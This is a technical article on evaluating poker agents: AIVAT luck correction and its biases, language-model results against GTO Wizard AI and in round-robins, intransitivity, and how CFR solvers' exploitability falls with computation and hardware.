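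The river game shows why this works. Suppose the bettor bets 80 times in 100 hands instead of the expected 75. If the value function rates a bet d higher than a check, each bet counts as d/4 of good luck and each check as 3d/4 of bad luck. The luck over the 100 hands totals 80 × d/4 − 20 × 3d/4 = 5d. Someone who has seen the hands can therefore raise the bettor's average by 5,000 mbb per hand by setting d to −100,000 mbb. Before the match, no one knows whether there will be too many bets or too few, so the error from a d chosen then averages out over repeated matches. The version with thousands of adjustable numbers is more dangerous because it can also make the variance look small.

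Kim and Sandholm recommend finalizing the value function before looking at the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they say their experiment is not a criticism of the Pluribus results. The function can be learned from an agent's earlier games against itself. If the match is the only source of data, researchers can split it into parts and evaluate each part with a function trained on the others.

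Kim and Sandholm used such a split to test an extension of the method for value functions that estimate their own uncertainty. The extension calculates the uncertainty of each hand's corrected result and gives more weight to the more certain hands. On the Pluribus data, this reduced the standard error from 99 to 75 mbb/h, which they report as a 43% reduction in the number of hands needed.

However, simply counting chips gave a standard error of 88, which was already better than the starting point of 99. Measured against 88, the saving is about 27%. The earlier Pluribus study had a standard error of only 25 because it had access to the program's action probabilities and could apply AIVAT in full.

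Unequal weights can also bias the result. Suppose a player wins 100 mbb in nine hands out of ten and loses 1,000 in the tenth, for a true average of −10. If the large losses are harder to estimate and each gets a quarter of the weight of a win, the weighted average is +70. Kim and Sandholm estimate a bias of 3 mbb/h for their main version, far below the reduction in standard error. But with two other kinds of value function, the weighting moved Pluribus's result from −80 to about 0, and the estimated bias was 80. They argue that all three versions should be unbiased under the models' statistical assumptions, but the results for the other two are a good reason to check the bias each time.

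### Reading the "±"

A figure after "±" may be a standard error or a 95% interval, which is almost twice as wide, and papers don't always make clear which one they report. Moravčík and colleagues label theirs as 95% intervals, and Kim and Sandholm report standard errors. Provost and colleagues describe every "±" in their main results as the standard deviation of the match, but their detailed results show a mixture. The figures for five GPT models are one standard error, while the others are about 1.96 standard errors. As a 95% interval, GPT-5.3's ±30 mbb/h becomes ±60, compared with ±86 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose reported figure is already a 95% interval.

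Li and colleagues label the "±" in their main table as one standard error, but state in their appendix that all confidence intervals are 95%. Claude Opus 4.7 with expert advice scored −87 ± 64 mbb/h. If 64 is half the width of a 95% interval, the model clearly lost to GTO Wizard AI. If it is one standard error, the 95% interval runs from −212 to +38, and neither the loss nor the model's improvement over its ordinary prompt is statistically significant. The second reading would also reduce the earlier bound on Claude Opus 4.6's exploitability from about 50 mbb/h to about 23.

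Estimates of how many hands AIVAT saves also need care, because they disagree. Provost and colleagues say that their benchmark needs ten times fewer hands, the same factor that Burch and colleagues found. Li and colleagues say that the same benchmark reduces variance thirtyfold, which would mean thirty times fewer hands. A 5,000-hand test would then be equivalent to either 50,000 or 150,000 ordinary hands. Neither the Provost paper nor the Li paper reports the raw standard deviations needed to check.

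AIVAT probably doesn't reduce the number of hands needed by the same factor for every player. Over the same 5,000 hands, the standard error after AIVAT was 30 mbb/h for GPT-5.3 and 131 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 would need about 18 times as many hands for equal precision. A match's own standard error is a better guide than a general claim about how many hands AIVAT saves.

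## What match results show about closeness to equilibrium

An agent's win rate can differ greatly from its exploitability, even when the match is long enough to measure the win rate to any desired precision.

### Programs against professionals

In 2015, professionals beat Claudico by 91 or 92 mbb/h, depending on the source, over 80,000 hands. A poker news site called this a "huge margin of victory", although the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

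Moravčík and colleagues tested their program, DeepStack, against 33 self-described professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit the players. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, with prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the top three finishers. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/h in chips over 44,852 hands, or 486 ± 40 after AIVAT removed much of the luck.

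The margin varied widely from player to player. Eleven people completed all 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline, and they lost an average of 394 mbb/h. The most successful, Martin Sturc, lost 70 ± 119 mbb/h, a result that is not statistically significant. Two others lost more than 1,000 mbb/h, so they would have done better to fold every hand. The 22 players who stopped early lost about 742 mbb/h as a group. There were only three prizes, so a player who had fallen behind had little reason to finish or to concentrate.

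DeepStack played the same way throughout, so its distance from equilibrium cannot explain why it won 70 mbb/h from one professional and 1,009 from another. Its overall win rate of 486 mbb/h depends partly on who signed up and how long they kept playing.

From 11 to 30 January 2017, Libratus played a more specialised team, four professionals who specialised in heads-up no-limit, and won. It used abstraction early in each hand and re-solved the actual situation near the end. Abstraction had left earlier programs exploitable for thousands of mbb/h. The four specialists failed to profit from any such weakness in about three weeks, which is good evidence of strong play but doesn't rule the weakness out.

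### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

GTO Wizard sells poker study software built around a program called GTO Wizard AI. The program trained on hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and it works out its strategy during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, do not say whether the "±" is a standard error or a 95% interval, but the win is clear either way.

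Beating Slumbot is weak evidence that GTO Wizard AI is close to equilibrium. Provost and colleagues themselves describe Slumbot as open to exploitation because it plans for a limited set of bets. Local best response won about 4,000 mbb/h against the 2016 version of Slumbot, roughly 20 times GTO Wizard AI's margin over the version it played.

In March 2026 the company published a benchmark in which each language model played GTO Wizard AI for 5,000 hands in the usual 200-big-blind format. The models received a text description of the hand so far and had to reply with an action and a brief reason. They had no calculators or other tools. The prompt included the opponent's identity and an instruction to maximise expected winnings.

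| Player | Result (mbb/h, 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 ± 60 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 ± 73 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −182 ± 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −223 ± 101 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −301 ± 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −392 ± 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 ± 124 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −575 ± 135 |
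| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 |
| GPT-4o | −609 ± 150 |
| *Always folds* | −646 ± 34 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −1,079 ± 178 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −1,897 ± 299 |
| *Always checks or calls* | −2,410 ± 262 |
| *Acts at random* | −2,849 ± 296 |
| *Always goes all-in* | −3,806 ± 43 |

Three models did clearly worse than folding every hand, and three others were statistically indistinguishable from that baseline. Some errors were very basic. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 misidentified whether its two cards shared a suit. GPT-4 once credited both players with five fives when the board had three.

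These scores are already out of date. In April and May 2026, Li and colleagues ran newer models against the same opponent, both with an ordinary prompt and with PokerSkill, their system for giving a model expert advice at each decision. A conventional program classifies the situation, using about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand, then retrieves the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players.

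PokerSkill also gives each hand a budget for attack and another for defence. Every bet uses some of the budget, and larger bets use more, so a medium-strength hand might justify calling one large bet but not three. The remaining budget determines a short list of reasonable actions, and the model chooses one.

| Model | Ordinary prompt (mbb/h) | With PokerSkill (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
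| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| No model, rules only | – | −132 ± 19 |

*The "±" figures are as Li and colleagues print them.*

The last row is for a version that always takes the first action on the list. It did as well as GPT-5.5 did without the rules, and combining the two more than halved the loss. Li and colleagues argue that the models already contain a lot of poker knowledge but often apply the wrong principle to the hand. In one case they quote, Claude Opus 4.6 held a full house but described its cards as a king and a queen with no pair. A program that reads the cards correctly prevents this kind of mistake.

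With PokerSkill, all three models lost less than the 194 mbb/h that Slumbot lost, and Li and colleagues say the models outperform Slumbot. They acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. None of the models played Slumbot, and two players' results against a third don't determine how they would do against each other.

GTO Wizard has a commercial interest in all these figures, because it supplies the opponent, the server and the luck adjustment. Provost and colleagues say their program's exploitability is close to zero, but they publish no measurement of it. They also call the program the strongest no-limit agent, based only on the Slumbot match. Outside researchers can play against it through a public interface, as Li and colleagues did, but they can't inspect its strategy.

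### Value errors and frequency errors

The simplest players in the benchmark show how little of a player's exploitability a match may reveal. GTO Wizard AI won 646 of the 750 mbb/h that always folding can lose, because it sometimes folds first as the dealer. Each such fold changes the result by 1,500 mbb, and it can happen in half of the hands. If GTO Wizard AI folds a fraction q of its hands as dealer and takes every other pot, the player loses

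750 − 750q

A loss of 646 implies that q is about 14%.

GTO Wizard AI won 86% of what a best response would have won from the player who always folds. It won less than 5% of the maximum from the player who always calls, whose exploitability is about 50,000 mbb/h. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt, so it kept betting as if this opponent might fold.

Provost and colleagues explain such gaps by distinguishing two kinds of error. A value error is an action that an equilibrium strategy never takes and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency error is taking an action too often or too rarely when an equilibrium strategy takes it some of the time. They say their benchmark measures only value errors.

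This follows from the definition of equilibrium. If an equilibrium strategy sometimes calls and sometimes folds with a hand, the two actions must be worth the same against an equilibrium opponent. Otherwise, the player could gain by always choosing the better one. Any mixture of the two therefore earns the same amount from that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every game to one who always plays paper. Similarly, the caller in the earlier river game could always call or always fold without losing anything extra to an equilibrium bettor.

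GPT-5.3 appears to make frequency errors before the flop. When the dealer raised, it reraised with only its very best hands and called with almost all the others. An opponent who noticed could fold most hands to the reraise. Provost and colleagues think such errors probably make the language models highly exploitable, since the models choose the action that looks best for the hand they hold and rarely mix actions.

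The rules-only version of PokerSkill is probably another example. It always takes the first action on its list, and Li and colleagues have published the code, so a prepared opponent could infer a lot about its cards from each bet. Yet it lost only 132 mbb/h, less than Slumbot did.

The benchmark separates the two kinds of error only as well as GTO Wizard AI approximates equilibrium. For example, if GTO Wizard AI bluffs too much in some situation, a model that calls too much there will gain from doing so. Provost and colleagues hope to add an opponent that adapts, which would let the benchmark measure frequency errors too.

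### Why a win sets no limit

Winning a match shows only that one particular opponent does not beat the strategy by a large margin. Strength in poker is also not transitive. A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A, so an agent that beats a strong player may still lose to someone whom that player beats.

The river game, with a pot and a bet of 1 big blind, can produce such a cycle. Suppose three players take both seats equally often and always bet the best hand.

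| Player | Bluffs with worthless hands | Calls a bet | Exploitability (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always | Half the time | 125 |
| B | Never | Never | 250 |
| C | Half the time | Always | 125 |

- **A beats B.** As the bettor, A wins 1,000 mbb because B never calls. In the other seat, A concedes 750. The average gain over the two seats is 125.
- **B beats C.** B wins 1,000 because C pays off every best hand, and concedes 750. The gain is again 125.
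- **C beats A.** C wins 750 as the bettor and concedes only 500, because C calls all of A's bluffs. The gain is 125 once more.

B is twice as exploitable as C but still beats it. An equilibrium player would draw with all three, so even a draw against one does not put an upper bound on a strategy's exploitability.

Round-robin results for language models suggest similar patterns. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played one another for 20,000 hands per pair, or 900,000 in total, with stacks of 100 big blinds. Within each 100-hand match, a model could review all the earlier hands, including the opponent's cards, so it could adapt. GPT-5.2 came first with an average win of 466 mbb/h and was the only model to win most of its matches against every opponent.

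Below first place, the results were less consistent. GPT-5 mini finished last, losing 949 mbb/h, but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. It lost most of its matches against each of the other seven models. If either Gemini model beat any of those seven, the results contain a cycle. Gemini 3 Flash probably did, since it made a profit overall, but the published description doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

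Grok 4 finished third in winnings, even though it won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. It compensated with large wins over weak players, including GPT-5 mini, against which it won 90% of its matches. It ranked very differently against GTO Wizard AI.

| Model | Against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/h) | In the round-robin (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −223 ± 101 | +176 ± 60 |
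| Gemini 3 Pro | −301 ± 75 | −152 ± 40 |
| Grok 4 | −600 ± 151 | +271 ± 120 |

Grok 4 did much worse than Gemini 3 Pro against GTO Wizard AI and much better in the round-robin, and both differences are statistically significant. The two events used different stacks, prompts and access to past hands, which may explain part of the reversal. Grok 4's style probably explains some of it. In the big blind, it reraised 57% of the time when the dealer raised, far more than any other model. Reraising so often can make money from opponents who respond badly, but probably not from a near-equilibrium opponent.

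Winning more from weak opponents can also be a separate skill from playing close to equilibrium. Murgoci and colleagues trained a Leduc hold'em agent that remembers earlier hands against the same opponent. It won twice as much from flawed players as a baseline that treats every hand separately, but the two did about equally well against an equilibrium player.

A more recent ranking covers newer models but doesn't report winnings. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives 28 models Elo ratings based on nearly 30,000 poker matches of 100 hands, using data up to 8 October. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. GPT-6 Astra led with 439 points, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412, though all three intervals overlap. GPT-5.4, second in the March benchmark, had 312. The gap of 127 points implies that GPT-6 Astra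 would win about two thirds of its matches against GPT-5.4. The poker ranking does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models.

Elo ratings can't be converted into mbb/h because they are calculated from who won each match, not how much they won by. Each player also has a single rating, so the ratings can't represent a cycle. No set of ratings for A, B and C from the river game could put every winner above the player it beat.

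Matches against an agent's earlier versions have the same limitation. The results of MMPO, the self-taught agent described earlier, levelled off against Slumbot as training continued, but Kubíček and colleagues found that newer versions still did better against older ones. MMPO may have been correcting errors that Slumbot doesn't exploit. It may also have been learning to beat its recent strategies without getting closer to equilibrium, as a rock-paper-scissors player would by switching from rock to paper to scissors.

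### The case for matches

Despite these problems, matches are often the only practical test in full no-limit hold'em, where exact exploitability is infeasible to compute. A match requires only the agent's actions, so it can compare a solver, a language model and a person in the same way.

A match also tests the whole agent as it plays. The proof about DeepStack's method doesn't cover the version that played the professionals, but the match result reflects that version's shortcuts and the errors of its neural networks. Similarly, an analysis of a language model's strategy on paper could easily miss that the model misreads its cards in one hand out of 50.

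A loss puts a lower bound on exploitability. GPT-5.3's loss of 160 ± 60 mbb/h implies an exploitability of at least about 100, and GPT-5.4 Nano's implies at least about 1,600. Matches against a near-equilibrium opponent are particularly useful because every agent faces the same test and loses chips for its value errors. These errors matter in practice because they lose money even against opponents who are not trying to exploit them. On this measure, OpenAI's models improved from a loss of 1,362 mbb/h to 160 in under three years, and they would show an improvement against any plausible choice of opponent.

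In limit hold'em, researchers can check how well such losses track exploitability, because they know both figures for the eight older programs that played Cepheus. The programs that lost less were generally less exploitable, but the ratio of loss to exploitability varied widely. It was 4% for Hyperborean 2009, 25% for CFR-BR, and between 7% and 10% for the other six. Losses to a near-equilibrium opponent can therefore show broad progress towards equilibrium, but no single factor reliably converts them into exploitability, even in limit hold'em, where the measurements are best.

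## How exploitability falls with computation

Most poker solvers use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays a game against itself over many iterations and approaches equilibrium. A solver's exploitability therefore depends on how long it runs. Exploitability is guaranteed to fall only slowly, but with modern versions of CFR it falls much faster.

### One iteration of CFR

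For every action at every information set, CFR keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more the player would have won by always taking that action there than by following the strategies actually used. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The solver walks down the game tree and calculates how likely each situation is under the current strategies.
2. It walks back up and values each action. It weights the result by the chance of the deal and the opponent's actions, but leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had set out to reach that situation. This is the "counterfactual" part.
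3. It subtracts the value of the current strategy from the value of each action and adds the difference to that action's regret.
4. It sets the next strategy in proportion to the positive regrets, a rule known as regret matching. If no regret is positive, it chooses evenly. It also adds the current strategy to a running average.

In the earlier river game, the pot and the bet are 1 big blind each. Both players start by choosing each action with equal probability, so the caller faces a bet from the best hand with probability 0.25 and a bluff with probability 0.25. Calling is worth 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 big blinds, or 250 mbb, and folding is worth 0. The caller's even mixture is worth 125 mbb, so the regret for calling rises by 125 mbb and the regret for folding falls by 125 mbb. As a result, the caller always calls in the next iteration.

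| Iteration | Bettor bluffs with worthless hands | Caller calls | Regret for bluffing afterwards (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | −250 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | −750 |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | −500 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | +500 |
| 7 | 67% | 0% | +667 |

The strategies cycle. The caller calls too much, so the bettor stops bluffing, so the caller stops calling, and eventually the bettor bluffs again. By the seventh iteration the caller always folds, which is exploitable for 250 mbb. But averaged over the seven iterations, the caller calls 39% of the time, which is exploitable for only 54 mbb. This is why CFR normally outputs the average strategy.

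### From regret to exploitability

Let R₁ be player 1's total regret after T iterations, measured against the best single strategy for the whole game. Facing each of the opponent's past strategies once is equivalent, on average, to facing their average σ̄₂ every time. Player 1's average regret is therefore the best-response value against σ̄₂, minus what player 1 actually won per iteration:

R₁ ÷ T = B(σ̄₂) − player 1's average winnings

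R₂ ÷ T = B(σ̄₁) − player 2's average winnings

The winnings cancel in a zero-sum game, so the two average regrets add up to B(σ̄₁) + B(σ̄₂), which is NashConv. Half of that is the exploitability:

ε(σ̄₁, σ̄₂) = ½ × (R₁ ÷ T + R₂ ÷ T)

If neither player's average regret exceeds 1 mbb, the average strategies are exploitable for at most 1 mbb/h.

Regret matching limits how fast regret can grow. Suppose that a player chooses among |A| actions, and that their values never differ by more than L. Squaring the positive regrets and adding them up gives a measure of how far behind the player is. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* gives a short proof that this sum grows by at most |A|L² per iteration. The new regrets could make it grow faster only if they tended to favour actions with high regret already. But the player chooses actions in proportion to those old regrets, so the new regrets average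 exactly zero when weighted by the old ones. After T iterations, the sum is at most |A|L²T, and no single regret can exceed its square root:

R ≤ L√(|A|T), so R ÷ T ≤ L√(|A| ÷ T)

This is the 1/√T rate. With two actions and L equal to 1 big blind, the formula guarantees an average regret of at most 10 mbb after 20,000 iterations and 1 mbb after two million. Reducing the guaranteed regret to a tenth requires a hundred times as many iterations, just as narrowing a match's confidence interval to a tenth of its width requires a hundred times as many hands.

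For a full game, CFR applies regret matching at each information set, and the sum of the regrets at these sets limits the player's total regret. The resulting guarantee is extremely loose. For a game with the size and stakes of limit hold'em, the theorem in the same paper would require about 10^36 iterations to guarantee an exploitability of 1 mbb/h, but the program Cepheus reached that level in 1,579 iterations.

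### Faster versions

The most important difference between CFR+ and the original algorithm is that CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration, so an action that has done badly can return as soon as it becomes useful. In the river game, bluffing had a regret of −750 mbb after iteration 3, so CFR took three more iterations to bring it above zero, even though bluffing became profitable in iteration 4. With the reset, its regret after iteration 4 is +300 mbb, and the bettor bluffs with 55% of worthless hands in iteration 5.

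CFR+ also gives iteration t a weight of t when averaging the strategies, so the second half of a run counts for about three quarters of the average and poor early strategies have less influence. The players update in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy within the same iteration. CFR+ covers the whole game tree on every iteration, whereas many CFR programs sample parts of it.

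The worst-case bound for CFR+ is no better than for CFR, but *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* proves an advantage when the best action changes during the run. Measured against a strategy that may switch actions once, the regret of original regret matching can grow in proportion to the number of iterations, T. When negative regrets are reset to zero, as in CFR+, it grows only with √T. The paper describes this as a partial explanation for CFR+'s speed.

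On ten random matrix games with 1,000 options for each player, CFR took 510 iterations to reach an exploitability of 10^-3, and CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 10^-4 after 331 iterations and 10^-6 after 4,836, while CFR had not reached 10^-4 after 10,000. CFR+ needed about four times as many iterations for each tenfold reduction in exploitability, whereas the worst-case bound allows for a hundred times as many.

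Two later variants change the regret totals in other ways. Discounted CFR shrinks old regrets over time, at different rates for positive and negative ones, and gives early strategies less weight in the average. Predictive CFR+ keeps the reset but counts the latest iteration's regret twice when choosing the next strategy, using it as a forecast of the next iteration's regret. The forecast is accurate if the opponent's strategy changes slowly.

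In *GPU-CFR*, Li and Huang compared the four algorithms on a small no-limit subgame that starts on the turn. The pot is 20 chips and each player has one of 12 possible hands. The table gives exploitability in chips after 1,000 iterations, calculated as half of NashConv.

| Algorithm | Players update in turn | As a share of the pot | Players update together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 5.25 × 10^-2 | 0.26% | 2.09 × 10^-1 |
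| CFR+ | 9.33 × 10^-4 | 0.0047% | 1.62 × 10^-2 |
| Discounted CFR | 2.70 × 10^-4 | 0.0014% | 1.76 × 10^-2 |
| Predictive CFR+ | 9.94 × 10^-4 | 0.0050% | 1.52 × 10^-3 |

The subgame has no blinds, so converting these figures to mbb requires assuming a big blind. If it were 2 chips, CFR's exploitability would be 26 mbb each time play reached this turn, compared with 0.5 for CFR+ and 0.1 for discounted CFR.

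When players updated in turn, CFR's exploitability was 56 times that of CFR+ and 194 times that of discounted CFR. If its exploitability fell at the 1/√T rate, CFR would need about three million iterations to match CFR+ and 38 million to match discounted CFR.

These ratios probably exaggerate the advantage of CFR+ over ordinary CFR. Li and Huang appear to have given later iterations of CFR more weight in the average, which helps CFR+ but tends to hurt CFR. In Leduc hold'em, their CFR reached an exploitability of 0.104 chips after 1,000 iterations, while *OpenSpiel*'s version, which weights all iterations equally, reached 0.0118. Even so, *OpenSpiel*'s CFR was 46 times as exploitable as its CFR+.

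With players updating in turn, discounted CFR and predictive CFR+ each did best in six of the twelve games. Discounted CFR did best on both hold'em subgames and on Leduc. Updating in turn takes about twice as much work per iteration, but after Li and Huang allowed for this, it was still better in 41 of 48 comparisons.

In the same study, three programs ran CFR+ on a river subgame, and their exploitability fell by factors of 31, 38 and 46 between 1,000 and 8,000 iterations. The 1/√T rate predicts a factor of only 2.8. At the measured rates, cutting exploitability to a tenth takes about four times as many iterations. Progress was slower on a much larger endgame from Libratus, with 36 million states. Five times as many iterations reduced one program's exploitability from 77.2 chips to 10.8, a factor of seven, compared with the 2.2 that theory predicts.

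Such measurements describe particular games and ranges of iterations, so they are a poor basis for long extrapolations. Rounding can also affect them, because a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences this causes can grow as the solver runs. After 1,000 iterations of CFR on Leduc, eight otherwise identical runs differed in exploitability by up to 65% of the median. Li and Huang therefore compared the algorithms on an ordinary processor, which gave the same result every time.

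### What Cepheus cost

Cepheus is the largest published example of this kind of calculation. Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, for a total of 4,800 cores. One computer handled the start of the game, and the other 199 shared the subgames. The run took 1,579 iterations, which averaged 61 minutes each. Its reported length was 68.5 days, or 900 core-years.

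Storage was as much of an obstacle as time. CFR stores a regret and an average-strategy value for every action at every information set. At four bytes per value, these would have filled 262 TiB, or about 21 bytes for each of the 1.38 × 10^13 information sets. That works out to between two and three actions per information set, as expected in limit hold'em.

The researchers reduced this to 10.9 TiB, a factor of 24. They rounded the values to integers and sorted similar boards and hands next to each other, so that each value helped predict the next. They then compressed only the prediction errors, at a ratio of about 13 to 1. Most of the remaining saving came from leaving out the average strategy, which halves the data. Rounding too coarsely can stop a solver from converging. In Rhode Island hold'em, a smaller research game, the solver failed to reach 1 mbb/h within 2,000 iterations at four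 of the eleven rounding levels they tested.

Cepheus uses the current strategy from CFR+ instead of the average. The researchers also computed an average during the run but discarded it because it was more exploitable. No theorem guarantees that the current strategy of CFR+ will converge, so they relied on its behaviour in smaller games and then checked the result with an exact best response, which gave an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h.

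Bowling and colleagues plotted exploitability against CPU-years on logarithmic axes but gave no table of intermediate values. The horizontal axis starts at 1 CPU-year, or about two iterations at 0.57 core-years each. At the guaranteed rate, reducing the final exploitability to a tenth would have taken 90,000 core-years. If Cepheus had kept improving as fast as CFR+ did in the small games above, the same reduction would have taken roughly 3,600.

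### More iterations on the wrong game

When a solver uses an abstraction, lower regret no longer guarantees lower exploitability in the full game. The solver measures regret only against the strategies in its smaller game, so more iterations make the result harder to beat for an opponent limited to those strategies, but a real opponent can use others.

The matrix game from the discussion of abstraction shows how exploitability can rise as a result. The row player wins 8 with A and 5 with B if the opponent plays c, but 0 with A and 6 with B if the opponent plays d. Suppose the abstraction leaves out d. CFR starts with an even mixture of A and B, then plays A in every later iteration because A wins more against c.

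| Iterations | A's share of the average strategy | Exploitability in the abstraction | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.15 | 5.03 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 0.015 | 5.30 |

The solver converges quickly on the solution of its own game, while its strategy becomes more than twice as exploitable in the full one.

The overfitting that Johanson and colleagues saw in limit hold'em probably has a similar cause. Early iterations remove errors that almost any opponent could exploit, such as folding very strong hands, while later iterations increasingly tune the strategy to weaknesses that only the abstract opponent has.

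More computation may do little to reduce exploitability when the abstraction is the main problem, as the no-limit agent Full Cards shows. Moravčík and colleagues used about 14 CPU-years to solve it, and its strategy filled almost 2 TB of memory. It still lost heavily to bet sizes outside its abstraction, and more iterations could not have enabled it to distinguish bets that its abstract game did not contain. By contrast, CFR-BR's exploitability in the full game falls as it runs, because its training opponent is not limited to the abstraction.

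### Computing in advance or during the hand

Cepheus did all its solving in advance and only looks up its strategy during play. That was impossible for full no-limit hold'em, so later programs also solved parts of the game during the hand. A single figure for computation can therefore be misleading.

Most of DeepStack's computation took place before the match. Moravčík and colleagues solved ten million random turn situations to train one neural network, which took more than 175 core-years on a cluster with 6,144 cores, or about nine core-minutes per situation. They also solved one million flop situations, using half a year of graphics-processor time spread over 20 processors.

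During a hand, DeepStack ran 1,000 iterations for each decision before the river and 2,000 for each decision on the river, using a single GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card. It took an average of 3.0 seconds per action, compared with 15.4 for its human opponents. At 7.2 seconds per hand, the whole match of 44,852 hands took less than four days of computation.

The two kinds of computation reduce different errors. In the guarantee for DeepStack's method, which assumes that it considers every legal bet, exploitability is less than

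k₁ε + k₂ ÷ √T

where ε here is the largest error in the networks' estimates, T is the number of iterations per decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More time per decision shrinks only the second term. Reducing the first requires better networks, which usually means more computation in advance.

A program with limited time also has to choose between more iterations and more bet sizes. In DeepStack's tests on 100 random river situations, a tree with nine bet sizes gave a total error of 18.1 mbb across all hands after 1,000 iterations. A tree with only pot-sized and all-in bets was about a ninth of the size and had an error of 25.5 mbb. The researchers considered the smaller tree an excellent trade-off.

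Libratus re-solved only near the end of each hand and used a supercomputer both before and during play. Modicum, which Brown, Sandholm and Amos introduced in 2018, ran on a four-core processor. It kept the computation manageable by searching only part of the way to the end of the hand and estimating the value of what followed.

*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system that runs on a single desktop machine, an NVIDIA DGX Spark. Five processor threads share the work of each iteration while a graphics processor evaluates the positions where the search stops. On a tree with 1.08 billion game situations, an iteration after the flop takes 47 to 54 milliseconds, so 92 to 106 iterations fit in five seconds. Only smaller trees allow the "hundreds of iterations" within a few seconds claimed in the paper's summary. With shallower stacks, for example,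 an iteration on the flop takes 6.8 milliseconds, so the system could complete over 700 in five seconds.

The paper describes 100 iterations as enough for strong play but does not report the exploitability they achieve on the large tree. DeepStack ran ten times as many iterations on the flop, although the newer system uses discounted CFR, which usually converges faster. The newer system's tree is also far larger than DeepStack's, which had about 10 million decision points. The timings show that solving a very large tree during a hand no longer requires a supercomputer, but they don't measure how close the resulting strategy is to equilibrium.

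### What reasoning bought the language models

A language model's reasoning before each action is also computation during the hand, and users pay for it directly. Provost and colleagues recorded the cost and running time of the 5,000-hand tests they published in March 2026.

| Model | Cost | Hours | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/h, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | $1,915 | 636 | −178 ± 73 |
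| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | $1,041 | 446 | −160 ± 60 |
| GPT-4 | $403 | 13 | −1,362 ± 256 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $323 | 55 | −204 ± 86 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | $288 | 127 | −182 ± 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $142 | 14 | −223 ± 101 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $72 | 20 | −308 ± 45 |

GPT-5.4 at its highest setting cost 38 cents a hand, compared with 6 cents for GPT-5.3 at a lower setting. It lost 4 mbb/h less, but the 95% interval for that difference is about ±105, so either model could be much better than the other. At the same precision per hand, detecting a true difference of 4 mbb/h would take millions of hands and cost over a million dollars for GPT-5.4 alone.

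Comparing settings of the same model is more informative. GPT-5.3 cost 3.6 times as much at extra high reasoning as at high, and its result improved by 22 mbb/h, again well within the error. But reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.4, which lost 575 ± 135 mbb/h without it and about 400 less with it. Most of the benefit may come from moderate reasoning, although the data are too noisy to rule out a further gain at the highest setting.

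Cost is also a poor way to compare computation across models, because companies set different prices and older models can be expensive. GPT-4 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.6 and lost more than six times as much.

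## Comparing solver runtimes across hardware

A solver's exploitability is hard to judge without knowing how long the solver ran. Runtime depends on the program, the game and which steps are timed, as well as the hardware. Three papers from 2026 show how much these choices can change a runtime comparison.

In May 2026, Kim and Sandholm described a CFR solver that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, and compared it with the OpenSpiel library's CFR code running on an ordinary processor (CPU). Later that month, Li and Huang wrote that the GPU solver was much slower than the best single-threaded CPU code, and reported results for their own system, Parallel CFR. In September, they introduced their own GPU solver, GPU-CFR.

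| Solver | Machine | Compared with | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Sandholm's | GeForce RTX 4090 GPU | OpenSpiel on a 12-core Ryzen 9 CPU | Up to 18,889 times as fast as the Python code and 3,413 times as fast as the C++ code |
| Parallel CFR | DGX Spark desktop machine | PokerRL, an open-source poker solver | About 7 times lower exploitability in the same time, on one river tree |
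| GPU-CFR | A100 data-centre GPU | Kim and Sandholm's solver on the same A100 | 29.8 to 80.4 times as fast per iteration |

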